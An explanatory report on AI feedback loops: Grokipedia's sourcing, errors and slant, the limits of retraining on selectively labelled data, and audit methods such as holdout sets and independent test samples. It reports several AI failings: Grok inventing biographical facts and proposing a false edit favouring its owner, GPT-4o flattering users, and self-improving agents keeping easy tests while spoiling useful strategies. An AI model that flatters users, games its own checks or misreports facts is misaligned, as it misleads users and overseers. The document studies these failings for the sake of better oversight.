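| Articles citing a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, among articles without the Wikipedia notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |
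| Citations to sites rated 0.6 or higher out of 1 by outside experts | 27.4% | 21.3% |

Musk rejects Wikipedia's judgement of sources, so using it in the first four rows partly assumes what is in dispute. The outside ratings avoid that problem and support the same conclusion. Grokipedia also cites about twice as many sources, so an article is more likely to include at least one bad one. Most citations have no rating in either system, and a poor source does not make a sentence false. Triedman works part-time for a Wikimedia company but did this study independently.

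Triedman and Mantzarlis also found 1,050 citations to users' conversations with Grok. Grokipedia's article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt cites one that began with a request to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok's reply ended with a warning that some of the material was speculative. If xAI trains on Grokipedia, one user's leading question can help shape what the next model learns as fact.

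### Errors and slant in the result

Adair, a journalism professor who founded PolitiFact, found 32 errors in Grokipedia's article about him, although it was labeled as fact-checked by Grok. Seven of the errors appeared to be invented, including an award he never won. A second article merged him with a baseball manager of the same name. Wikipedia's much shorter article about him had no errors. Adair is well placed to check his own biography, but one person's biography cannot provide an error rate for millions of articles.

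Vlahos and colleagues used a larger sample but measured bias instead of accuracy. In March 2026 they collected Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles on 1,394 members of government from around the world. Experts had already scored the politicians' parties on nine dimensions, such as economic policy and gay rights. Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and a model from the French company Mistral then rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour).

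The models gave a biased rating 39% of the time for Grokipedia and 29.7% of the time for Wikipedia. Grokipedia favoured the economic right. The rating rose by 0.22 points for each standard deviation further right a politician's party stood, with the other dimensions held equal. Grokipedia was less favourable to supporters of gay rights, but more favourable to parties committed to free elections. Wikipedia favoured socially liberal politicians, but the effects were smaller. The nine dimensions explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and about 6% in Wikipedia's.

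All four models, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia, although Grok's gap was the smallest, at 0.04 points compared with 0.24 for Claude. No human raters checked these judgements, and the definition of neutrality came from Wikipedia's policy. Removing the definition switched few ratings between positive and negative, so its wording probably does not explain the result. The study cannot show whether the slant came from Grok's training or from the instructions xAI gave it for writing the encyclopedia.

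### Who gets a correction

Readers cannot edit Grokipedia directly. Instead, they propose a change, cite sources and try to persuade the AI, an experienced Wikipedia editor told the reporter Charlie Savage (*Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*, 2026).

By early 2026 Grok was also making most of the proposals. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that it made more than three-quarters of them, and that it accepted about two-thirds of its own and 70% of those from people. These rates do not suggest that Grok favours its own proposals, but they don't measure how well it judges them. On 31 January, for example, it proposed adding to Musk's entry that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein never mentioned Musk, although files released the day before had mentioned him several times.

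*Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) examined 225,496 suggested edits and found no decisions after late April. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, including a request to record that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. Reviews had stopped on both obscure and popular pages, and on pages about both American parties, so xAI does not seem to have been blocking particular topics. Before the halt, Grokipedia had approved 76.5% of factual updates.

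The public log had also become unreliable. After a mass rewrite in March, many edits that xAI's system had accepted appeared as rejected, even where their content seemed to be in the articles. Anyone using the log to study which corrections Grokipedia accepts would have reached the wrong conclusion.

Grokipedia began processing suggestions again in late September, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). A reader with documentary evidence could therefore have waited five months for a decision. When Musk disliked an answer, by contrast, he promised to change it by the next morning.

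### Use by other companies' models

Grokipedia's errors can spread beyond xAI. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that counted roughly 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in answers from other AI systems, most often ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million.

These systems cite Grokipedia when they search the web, but this does not mean that engineers trained them on it. Vlahos and colleagues treat such training as a possibility. Training on Grokipedia would be easy because its articles are on the open web, and Triedman and Mantzarlis have published nearly all of the original ones as a research dataset. A developer who wanted to exclude the articles would also have to find copies and paraphrases on other sites.

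### The case for xAI

Musk is right that existing text contains errors and slants. Vlahos and colleagues cite research that found a mild to moderate tendency for Wikipedia to describe right-of-centre public figures more negatively than left-of-centre ones. A model trained on Wikipedia without correction could inherit that tendency. Every developer filters its training data, if only to remove spam and duplicates, so deleting text is not in itself a sign of bad faith.

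AI can also improve an encyclopedia. Adair thinks Grokipedia is good at finding details in obscure sources and can add balance. He notes that Wikipedia's article about him contains no criticism of his work. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grok had turned a bare list of an actress's films into a clearer summary.

xAI has been more open than many competitors in one respect. After another unauthorised change in May 2025, it began publishing Grok's system prompts. TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* found that it and Anthropic were among the few major companies to do so. The published record is incomplete, however. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts partly on an instruction that, as Willison points out, did not appear in the history of its published prompts.

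### A test for any developer

Whatever the owner's politics, a rule for deleting errors passes a fair test if the developer states the rule in advance, applies it regardless of whom a claim favours, and changes its decisions when outsiders provide good evidence.

xAI has stated an aim, but "deleting errors" does not explain what evidence makes a statement an error. Its published prompts come closer to a rule, although they govern answers and not the choice of training text. The February 2025 instruction clearly failed the condition of even application, because it protected two named people, and xAI was right to reverse it. Grokipedia's approval of most factual updates showed some openness to evidence, but that ended without notice for five months. Musk's control of the company makes these safeguards more important. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a preliminary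 prospectus, says that he will elect a majority of the board for as long as he holds most of the votes attached to one class of shares.

Wikipedia does better on the first and third conditions. It publishes its source ratings and neutrality policy, and anyone can see past edits and dispute them. The evidence of political slant suggests its editors do not always apply those rules evenly.

Anthropic also gets a mixed result. It publishes Claude's system prompts and, as Vlahos and colleagues note, explicitly trained Claude to be "politically even-handed". Studies still place Claude among the majority of leading models that lean left of centre, so the stated aim alone does not establish that standards are applied evenly. Publishing prompts also doesn't let outsiders see which documents a company removed before training, or contest the removal.

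OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users was a less political failure, because the company gave expert testers' warnings no formal weight against users' approval. OpenAI has since promised release checks that would give those warnings some formal weight, but it still decides which warnings are serious enough to act on.

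## How to tell that a loop cannot reach the truth

Outsiders rarely see enough of a company's training process to judge how it treats errors. But they can sometimes show from a loop's design that retraining will not find the truth, even if everyone involved is honest. They do this by describing two possible worlds in which the ground truth differs but the company would have the same records.

### Two worlds with the same records

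Suppose that 90 of the publishers' 100 posts are true in world A but only 10 are true in world B, and that the wording of the posts doesn't help to tell the worlds apart. In both worlds, if the model flags these posts, the publishers appeal and the reviewers reverse the warnings. If the model doesn't flag them, nobody appeals. The flagging service's log is therefore the same in both worlds, whether or not the model flags the posts.

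More generally, suppose that every model a company could deploy would produce selected data with the same probability distribution in both worlds. The company starts with the same model in each. Training uses only the selected data, so the next model has the same distribution in both worlds, and so does every model after it. The final answer to any question is therefore equally likely in A and in B. But where the ground truth differs, an answer that is right in A is wrong in B, so

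$$\Pr\nolimits_A(\text{right}) + \Pr\nolimits_B(\text{right}) \le 1$$

In at least one of the two worlds, the system has at most a 50% chance of being right. The proof does not depend on the number of rounds or the size of the model, so increasing either cannot remove this limit.

*ExpEvolve* (2026) proves such a limit for a program that experiments in one environment but has to perform in another. Suppose the experiments cannot distinguish two possible worlds with different best choices, and in each world any other choice loses at least $\Delta$ compared with the best. Then the program's expected loss is at least $\Delta/2$ in at least one of the worlds, however many experiments it runs.

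An example from *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026), recast here in medical terms, shows that very little new evidence can be enough for a loop to reach the truth. A hospital has always used an old treatment that helps half its patients. A new treatment would help every patient in world A and none in world B. If the hospital chooses the new treatment with probability $p$, it falls short of the best possible result by $(1-p)/2$ in A and by $p/2$ in B. The larger shortfall is at least 1/4 however many old records the hospital studies, but giving the new treatment to a single patient would show which world it is in.

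Researchers call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) separates tasks that fail this condition from tasks that are merely noisy. Telling a coin that lands heads 49% of the time from one that lands heads 51% of the time is a noisy task, which takes thousands of flips but can be done. The number of the publishers' posts that are true is not identifiable, because no number of appeals would reveal it.

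### What the proof leaves open

The system can still be right, even though the proof applies to it. If its makers assumed from the start that established publishers mostly tell the truth, the model will be right in world A. But retraining contributed nothing to that result and would have left the same belief in place in world B.

Sound prior knowledge can also rule out one of the worlds. If independent fact-checkers had examined a random sample of these publishers' posts and found nine in ten true, world B would no longer be a serious possibility. The company's confidence would then rest on the fact-check, which outsiders could ask to see.

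A loop can also go wrong when its records are good enough to recover the truth. In the urn model of policing, patrols drifted away from the true crime rates, although a filter could have recovered those rates from the same records. Unlike the flagging service, which needs different data, that loop needed a better training method.

An auditor can look for a pair of worlds in a real system by imagining different facts in places where nobody checks them, then asking whether any record would change. Five questions help to find those places. Some answers prove that the loop cannot determine the facts there, while others are only a reason to investigate further.

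### Does every kind of case have some chance of a recorded outcome?

If a system can never record the outcomes of some cases, those outcomes could be anything that prior knowledge doesn't rule out. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants and 5% of those default, which is 3% of all applicants. The records fit any overall default rate from 3%, if the rejected 40% would all have repaid, to 43%, if they would all have defaulted. Economists call this partial identification because the data narrow the answer only to a range.

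More loans to the same kinds of people would make the 5% figure more precise, but the range would still be 40 points wide, because 40% of applicants have no recorded outcome. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, the width of such a range is proportional to the share of missing outcomes.

Now suppose the lender approves 400 randomly chosen applicants from the rejected group, and 80 of them default. That is 20%, so the estimate for all applicants becomes

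$$0.6 \times 5\% + 0.4 \times 20\% = 11\%$$

The 20% has a margin of error of about 3.9 points. Since the rejected group makes up 40% of applicants, this adds a margin of about 1.6 points to the total. The 400 loans have narrowed the range for the total from 40 points to about three. The 400 applicants must be chosen at random, because if loan officers had picked those who looked safest, the 20% would describe only safe-looking applicants.

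Kreditech, a German lender, collected data of this kind. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that the company granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants, and that these borrowers defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of those it normally accepted. Kreditech accepted about 69% of its other applicants. By a rough calculation, the people it rejected would have defaulted at about 3.2 times the rate of those it accepted. Kreditech could not have learned this from accepted borrowers alone.

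### Narrowing the range without random approvals

A lender can also narrow the range by making assumptions. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) shows how to calculate the range that each assumption implies. In the lending example, suppose the lender assumes that rejected applicants would default at a rate 0 to 20 percentage points higher than approved ones. The default rate for all applicants must then lie between 5% and 13%.

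Differences between loan officers can partly replace an experiment. Suppose the lender assigns applications to officers at random, and a lenient officer approves 80% of them, with 8% of the borrowers defaulting. The default rate for all of that officer's applicants would then be between 6.4%, if none of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, and 26.4%, if all of them would have. The same range applies to stricter officers' applicants, because random assignment gives every officer a similar mix.

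Rambachan and colleagues also calculate how wrong an assumption would have to be to overturn a conclusion. In data from a large Australian bank, a credit score looked more accurate for applicants with higher incomes, assuming that people with and without loans did not differ in unrecorded ways. The researchers report the "breakdown" level, the amount of unrecorded difference at which this gap would disappear, so readers can judge whether a difference of that size is plausible.

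Some conclusions hold whatever the missing outcomes are. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) ask whether an institution could replace its algorithm with one that is more accurate for each of two groups, without widening the gap between their approval rates. They make the assumption most favourable to the current algorithm, that it was right in every case nobody could check. If an alternative still makes fewer mistakes under this assumption, it is more accurate whatever the missing outcomes are.

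This test needs some recorded outcomes, both good and bad, for every kind of applicant. Liu and colleagues show that two stronger assumptions would make the whole trade-off between accuracy and fairness identifiable. The first is that every kind of applicant has a real chance of a recorded outcome. The second is that, among applicants with the same recorded attributes, whether an outcome is recorded is unrelated to whether it is good or bad.

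### Does any label come from outside the loop?

Without outside labels, even a large panel of AI graders may not narrow down the answer to a question at all. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026), an analyst wants to know what share of items are toxic and has only AI models' verdicts on them. If the models' errors can depend on one another in any way, every share from 0% to 100% is consistent with the verdicts, because the models might respond to toxic and harmless items in exactly the same way. Their verdicts would then contain no information about toxicity. Adding more models or repeating the question does not rule out this possibility.

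That possibility is far-fetched for a good model, but it takes items with known labels to exclude it. Suppose a panel flags 30% of posts as false. An outside test shows that it flags at least 80% of false posts and clears at least 90% of true ones. If $\theta$ is the share of posts that are false, the formula that Chen and colleagues use gives

$$\frac{0.3 + 0.9 - 1}{0.9} \le \theta \le \frac{0.3}{0.8}$$

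or between 22% and 37.5%.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured how wrong a company can be when it relies on its own grader for every measurement. A cheap model answered school mathematics problems, another model checked the answers, and the cheap model then trained on corrected versions of the rejected ones. The researchers had an answer key but kept it out of the loop. Based on the checker's verdicts, about 3% of the answers delivered to users were wrong in every round, while the true figure ranged from 14% to 32%. This was a single training run, but the researchers consider the gap far too large to be chance.

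Their theory describes a limit that would apply even if training worked well. Suppose the cheap model gets 40% of problems wrong and the checker accepts 30% of those wrong answers. Then 12% of all answers are wrong but accepted, and the loop never corrects them. The model could learn from all its other mistakes and still have an error rate of about 12%, unless those lessons also fixed some of the accepted errors. In the experiments, training made the cheap model worse.

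Agents that write their own tests have a similar problem. In experiments in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026), weaker agents often spoiled useful strategies while keeping tests that were easy to pass. Requiring the tests to become stricter did not reliably help. The paper concludes that agents need a test they can't write, see or directly optimise for. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), nobody has established the minimum rate of outside evidence needed to sustain improvement.

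### Does the selection rule depend on whom the output favours?

A selection rule that favours someone is a warning sign, but an auditor can sometimes correct for it. In the reference-work example, staff investigated 90% of complaints about errors unflattering to the owner and confirmed 450 errors. They investigated 10% of complaints about flattering errors and confirmed 50. If the company recorded these rates and staff chose complaints at random within each category, an auditor can divide each count of confirmed errors by its rate to get the original 500 of each kind.

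If staff never investigate complaints about flattering errors, nobody can tell from the records how many of these errors there are, so the loop can't settle the question. The calculation also fails if staff choose which complaints to investigate for reasons that nobody records. For example, if they investigate only the 10% that they expect to be groundless, they will confirm few errors, and dividing that number by 10% will give a total that is far too low.

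Rambachan and colleagues point out that judges deciding on bail and borrowers deciding whether to accept a loan probably also act on information missing from the data. Correcting for the recorded features would not remove the resulting bias.

### Do the grader's errors coincide with the model's?

A grader can correct a model only where it does not share the model's mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both accept a false claim with probability

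$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models err on 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, they both err on 0.5% of those claims. If the weaker model makes all of the stronger one's mistakes, they both err on 5%.

Models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

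Choosing a grader from another developer may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models and found that pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but did not consistently reduce how often both accepted a false claim. That rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models' internal signals and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

Improving a model without improving its checker can lead the checker to accept a larger share of the model's wrong answers. Rajput and colleagues kept the checker fixed and varied the size of the model that produced the answers. The checker accepted 12% of the smallest model's wrong answers but 55% of those from a model 28 times as large, whose mistakes were subtler.

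Graders' scores cannot reveal an error that all the graders share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) treats each score as the answer's quality plus the grader's error. If every grader gives an answer 8 out of 10, its quality may be 8, or it may be 5 with a shared error of 3. The scores and the amount of disagreement between graders are the same in both cases.

Contradictions can prove an error without labels. If a model accepts two opposite statements, such as that 8 is less than 9 and that 8 is greater than 9, it must be wrong about one of them. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs. Both accept the false statement in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those both also accept the true one. The contradictions reveal these 6 shared errors. In the other 4 pairs, both models accept only the false statement, which without labels looks the same as accepting only the true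 one. Gorbett and colleagues note that a model trained to be consistent rarely contradicts itself, whatever its error rate.

Agreement between models is better evidence that an answer is right when the models make different mistakes, because they are then less likely to agree on a wrong answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that consensus becomes more accurate as errors become less correlated. But on some questions every model still gives the same wrong answer, and their agreement cannot distinguish these questions from the ones they all get right.

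### What observation would make the system reverse a favoured output?

The makers should be able to name a record that could enter training and would push the model away from the output in question. For the publishers in the flagging service, no such record can exist, because every appeal ends in their favour and nothing else produces a label, so the loop cannot correct a false post from a publisher. If such a record could exist but has never appeared, its absence is only a warning sign, since the output may be true.

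*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested whether a medical question-answering system would change its answers after searching for evidence against them. The system generated eight initial answers to each exam question. All eight agreed on 746 questions, and on 100 of those (13.4%) the shared answer was wrong. After the search, wrong unanimous answers changed 14.0–26.5% of the time, compared with 3.3–5.5% for right ones.

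An answer that changes easily is therefore more likely to be wrong. But about three-quarters or more of the wrong answers stayed the same when challenged, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence of truth. A system may also change its answer when shown new evidence, even if that evidence never reaches its training data.

### Why good internal figures are not evidence of truth

An observation supports one world over another only if it is more likely in that world. Bayes' rule expresses this for any observation $d$:

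$$\frac{P(A \mid d)}{P(B \mid d)} = \frac{P(d \mid A)}{P(d \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If two worlds produce the same records, any figure a company calculates from those records is equally likely in both, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Someone who thought world A three times as likely as world B should still think so after a thousand rounds of retraining.

Convergence shows that retraining has stopped changing the model, which happens as readily at a false answer as at a true one. Good calibration and falling loss show that the predictions fit the recorded labels, so if those labels are biased, a better fit reproduces the bias. Successive versions of the model may agree because they trained on similarly selected data. Under majority voting, agreement rises in the same way whether the leading answer is true or false. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff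 Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) adds that when one family of models supplies the proposals, the targets and the judgements, a rising score may reflect only growing agreement among them.

Outside knowledge can turn such a figure into evidence. In the cancer-centre example, where everyone used to receive radiotherapy, the AUC rose although the new policy caused harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if nobody had received the treatment before, the same rise would mean the new policy helped. An evaluator cannot tell these two cases apart from the AUC alone, but can do so with a record of the old treatment policy.

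The same figures are also useful when labels come from an outside check. Suppose the lender's model predicts a 20% default rate for rejected applicants, and the lender approves 400 of them at random. If 80 default, the match is evidence that the model is right about that group on average, because the two rates might have differed if the model were wrong.

### When nobody can observe or agree on the truth

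Some facts exist but cannot be observed, such as whether the cardiac arrest patients described earlier would have recovered with continued treatment. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested prediction models on 1,068 patients with known outcomes and 1,429 for whom only experts' estimates were available.

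Models that ranked the known cases about equally well could still give very different probabilities for the unknown ones. Shen and colleagues' own model generally became less accurate on the known cases when it was trained to match the experts more closely. The data do not determine how much weight to give the experts, so whoever builds the model has to decide and should disclose the choice.

For other purposes, such as naming the greatest threat to civilisation, there may be no fact to find. People can also agree with every claim in an article and still disagree about whether it is neutral. The question is then whose standard the system applies. If its makers name a standard and the people who represent it, outsiders can test whether the system follows that standard.

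Suppose an online forum says its filter removes jokes that most members find unacceptable. It trains the filter on members' complaints, but only people who dislike a joke complain, so the records look the same whether 30% or 70% of members object. If the forum surveys 400 randomly chosen members about a type of joke and 30% object, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points, the filter should leave such jokes alone under the forum's stated standard. The survey can't show whether majority opinion is the right standard, or whether the people the jokes are about should have more say.

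Using each user's own preferences as the standard does not remove the problem, because a company usually infers those preferences from behaviour. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that a user who misperceives results can behave exactly like one who perceives them correctly in a different world. Suppose an assistant's suggestions work 80% of the time, but the user notices only half of the successes. This user will make the same choices as someone who notices every success but for whom the suggestions work 40% of the time. A company that observes only their choices cannot tell the two users apart.

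Experiments can reveal some biases of this kind. A user with confirmation bias may overlook the failures of an option that already seems reliable. In the model that Biechy and colleagues analyse, an observer can make that option fail several times in a row. A biased user will probably keep choosing it after an unbiased user would probably have abandoned it. But the test does not identify users who overlook successes, because they notice failures as well as anyone else. The test also requires deliberately giving people bad results. Even if a company could measure both what users choose and what they would choose with accurate information, it would still have to decide which to serve.

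## Audits that would reveal the problem

If two explanations fit the existing records equally well, an auditor needs a new kind of record to tell which is right. The auditor can get one by labelling cases independently, withholding the model from a random group, examining discarded data, retraining the model under a different selection rule, or planting errors. Most of these tests need access that only the company can give.

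### A test set kept out of the loop

The auditor draws a random sample from all the cases the system handled, including those on which it did nothing, and has people outside the company determine the truth about each one. The sample and its labels never enter training. For every new version, the auditor compares the error rate on this sample with the rate the company reports, both overall and for cases that favour different parties. A reported error rate that falls while the independently measured rate stays level or rises signals a problem.

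The sample can be small. In the flagging service, the log was the same whether 90, 50 or 10 of the publishers' 100 posts were true. By fact-checking a random 30 of those posts, an auditor could estimate the number of true posts to within about 15, which is enough to tell the three possibilities apart. The auditor needs a list of all cases and each version's output, but not the model itself.

A random sample revealed a problem with a model used by Sweden's Social Insurance Agency. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* analyses 6,129 investigations from 2017 into parents who had claimed benefits while caring for sick children. A machine-learning model had selected 5,082 cases, and the agency had selected the other 1,047 at random. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, but the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select them. Among people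 who had made no mistakes, it flagged women at more than 1.7 times the rate for men.

A check limited to the people the model flagged would have found a much smaller gap, because those flags were correct only 1.08 times as often for men as for women.

An auditor also has to decide in advance what counts as a bad result. The agency later designed a fairness check for the model. A group fails the first step only if its share of the people selected is at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through the whole check, and the model passed. The agency has since discontinued the model after the country's data protection authority intervened, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

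Random selection does not guarantee good labels. To estimate fraud, the agency checked a random sample of applications and counted an application as fraud if it had two or more wrongly paid days, without establishing whether the parent had meant to cheat. Under that rule, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes counted as fraud. With a threshold of four days, just over 6% would have. A model could do well on a test set labelled this way and still be poor at recognising fraud.

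### A group served without the model

If a model changes the outcomes it predicts, even perfect labels for past cases won't show what would have happened without it. The operator can find out by serving a randomly chosen group without the model. In the earlier heart-attack example, the retrained score settled at 28.6%. In a random group of 1,000 patients whose doctors had no score and gave no preventive treatment, about 400 would have heart attacks. The gap between the predicted and actual rates would reveal the problem.

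Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) propose this method for medical risk scores in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*. Doctors treat the random group, called a holdout set, according to ordinary practice, and the next version of the score trains only on those patients. The operator has to create this group deliberately. Patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace it, because the score helped determine who went untreated.

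Their main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. Suppose a health service sees 80,000 pregnancies a year and updates the score every five years. Using synthetic data that resembled the original study, the researchers estimated that the best holdout set would contain 10,271 of the 400,000 women (about 2.6%). A second method gave 13,313. The expected numbers of cases over five years were nearly the same, at 8,172 and 8,164 respectively, so the exact size matters little. They recommend erring on the large side, because too small a set can produce a poor score for everyone else.

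Some women in the holdout set will not get aspirin that the score would have prompted. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that a holdout set can be the more ethical choice, because it confines the harm to a small group while a biased update affects the whole population. The share of people in the holdout set also shrinks as the population grows. Under a common assumption about how fast predictions improve with more data, a population four times as large needs a holdout set only twice as large.

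An operator that cannot switch its model off can give the random group a frozen version, which is no longer updated. Comparing it with the current version shows what later retraining has changed. The comparison does not reveal faults that the frozen version already had, and the current version may do better only because its data are more recent.

Both forms of the test need the operator's cooperation, because only the operator can control who gets which model. The auditor should see the assignment list and the outcomes for everyone on it. The groups can also influence each other. A doctor who has used the score for years may treat patients in the holdout set as the score would have suggested, which makes the model's effect look too small. The comparison also reveals only differences in what the auditor measures, as OpenAI found when its randomised tests of GPT-4o measured approval and usage.

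### Adding noise to find feedback

Sometimes an operator only wants to know whether its predictions affect later predictions. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, add a small random amount $\nu_t$ to each prediction before the system uses it. If the next prediction $\hat y_{t+1}$ moves with that random amount, the system has feedback, because nothing else could connect the two. When the effect is proportional, its strength is

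$$\hat\beta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_{t+1},\,\nu_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(\nu_t)}$$

Suppose engineers raise a random half of a video site's predictions by 0.05 hours and lower the rest by 0.05. If the next predictions for the two halves differ by 0.06 hours on average, the feedback is $0.06/0.10 = 0.6$. A change in the videos' appeal would affect both halves equally, so it wouldn't alter this difference, but Hardt's method of comparing successive updates could count it as feedback.

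With many predictions, the noise can be small. If later predictions vary by 0.5 for other reasons and engineers add noise of 0.25 to 100,000 predictions, the standard error of $\hat\beta$ is $0.5/(0.25\sqrt{100{,}000})$, or about 0.006. Wager and colleagues added artificial feedback to logs from a search engine's classifier, and a version of the method for more complicated feedback recovered its general shape. The method measures how strongly a system responds to its own predictions, but it doesn't show whether those predictions are true.

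### What the selection rule threw away

An auditor who sees only the data a company kept may find nothing wrong. Suppose a company has 1,000 true statements that favour its owner and 1,000 equally well-sourced true statements that don't. It keeps 900 of the first and 600 of the second. Every statement in the training set is true, but the set favours the owner by three to two. To detect the bias, the auditor would also need to see the 500 discarded statements.

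To run this test, the auditor takes random samples of kept and discarded records and removes any sign of which is which. Independent raters then record whom each record favours and whether it is true. The result is bad if the company kept records favouring one party more often than records of equal quality favouring another.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) made a simpler comparison of this kind. It measured the share of named-entity mentions that different filters removed from samples of web text, and one word list removed between 1% and 4.2%. It also found that filters for text quality left most of the toxic content in place. An auditor could apply the same measure to mentions of an owner, its competitors and its critics.

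A difference in rejection rates may have an innocent cause. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) examined nearly 3.9 million suggested edits, of which reviewers rejected 15.67%. The rejected edits tended to make larger changes and to concern more highly rated posts than the accepted ones. If edits that criticised an owner were also longer than average, a rule against long edits would reject more of them even if nobody meant to protect the owner. The auditor should therefore compare edits of similar length and ask whether the company has a good reason for the rule. Because raters may also be biased, the audit should use raters with different views of the owner.

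The test is impossible if the company has deleted the material it filtered out. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, reports that the developers excluded web documents with a quality score below 0.8 and did not keep the raw data. Nobody can check directly whether that threshold removed more text from one side of a dispute than from the other.

### Retraining with a different rule

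A lopsided filter matters only if it changes the model. To test whether it does, engineers train two versions with the same starting point, settings and amount of data, but different selection rules. The auditor then compares them on the independent test set. If the version trained under the company's rule makes more errors in the owner's favour, the rule is responsible.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) compared collections of training text by training otherwise identical models, with 1.7 billion parameters, on 28 billion tokens from each collection. Without a comparison like this, even the people who built a filter can't tell what effect it had. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) describes a process that kept about 3 million of 9.7 million candidate records, but it doesn't attribute the model's performance to any single filter because the project never trained a version without that filter.

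*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency, audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although its selection process did not use race. The difference was especially large among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers.

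The agency's ordinary audits could not explain the difference, because they revealed errors only on returns the agency had chosen to examine. The researchers also had nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers. Using the random audits of people who claimed the credit, they trained one model to predict how much each person had overclaimed in tax credits, the IRS's published aim for its main programme of this kind. They trained another to predict all unpaid tax, whatever its source. They then simulated selecting the same share of claimants with each model as the IRS had audited.

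| How claimants are selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreported tax per selected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS's actual process | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | \$5,952 |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | \$10,164 |

The first model closely reproduced the actual disparity, and the second reversed it while finding more unpaid tax. Credits are capped, so a model that targets only overclaimed credits gives low priority to people who hide large business incomes, who were disproportionately not Black. The IRS may have practical reasons for its choice, since auditing business income costs more. But the disparity depended heavily on which errors the agency chose to look for, and more data of the same kind would not have changed that.

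Removing a filter altogether can be misleading, because the model may get worse simply from training on spam. A fairer comparison replaces the filter with one that keeps the same amount of data but ignores whom each item favours. Engineers should also repeat each training run several times, since chance alone produces some differences. One round of retraining may not be enough to reveal the problem. In the earlier example of ten questions, the overall error rate fell for four rounds before the one favoured falsehood pushed it up again. Repeating these runs on the largest models would be very expensive, and a smaller model may not respond to the filter in the same way.

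### Rerunning a public selection rule

Outsiders can run a version of this test on Community Notes, because the social network X publishes both the data and the code. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful or not. As Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, describe it, the core of the algorithm models user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

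$$r_{un} = \mu + h_u + i_n + f_u g_n$$

Here $\mu$ is a constant, $h_u$ is how generously the user tends to rate, and $f_u g_n$ is positive when the user and the note lean the same way politically. The remaining term, $i_n$, measures how helpful people find the note regardless of their politics. X shows the note to the public if $i_n$ is at least 0.4.

*Request a Note* (2025) reran the Community Notes algorithm and got the same status as X for 99.7% of notes. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) reran it with some raters removed. About 20% of raters had supplied 80% of the ratings, and the most active were more politically polarised than the rest. Excluding even a small fraction of these active raters substantially changed which notes the public would see, and the outcome often depended on a few dozen people.

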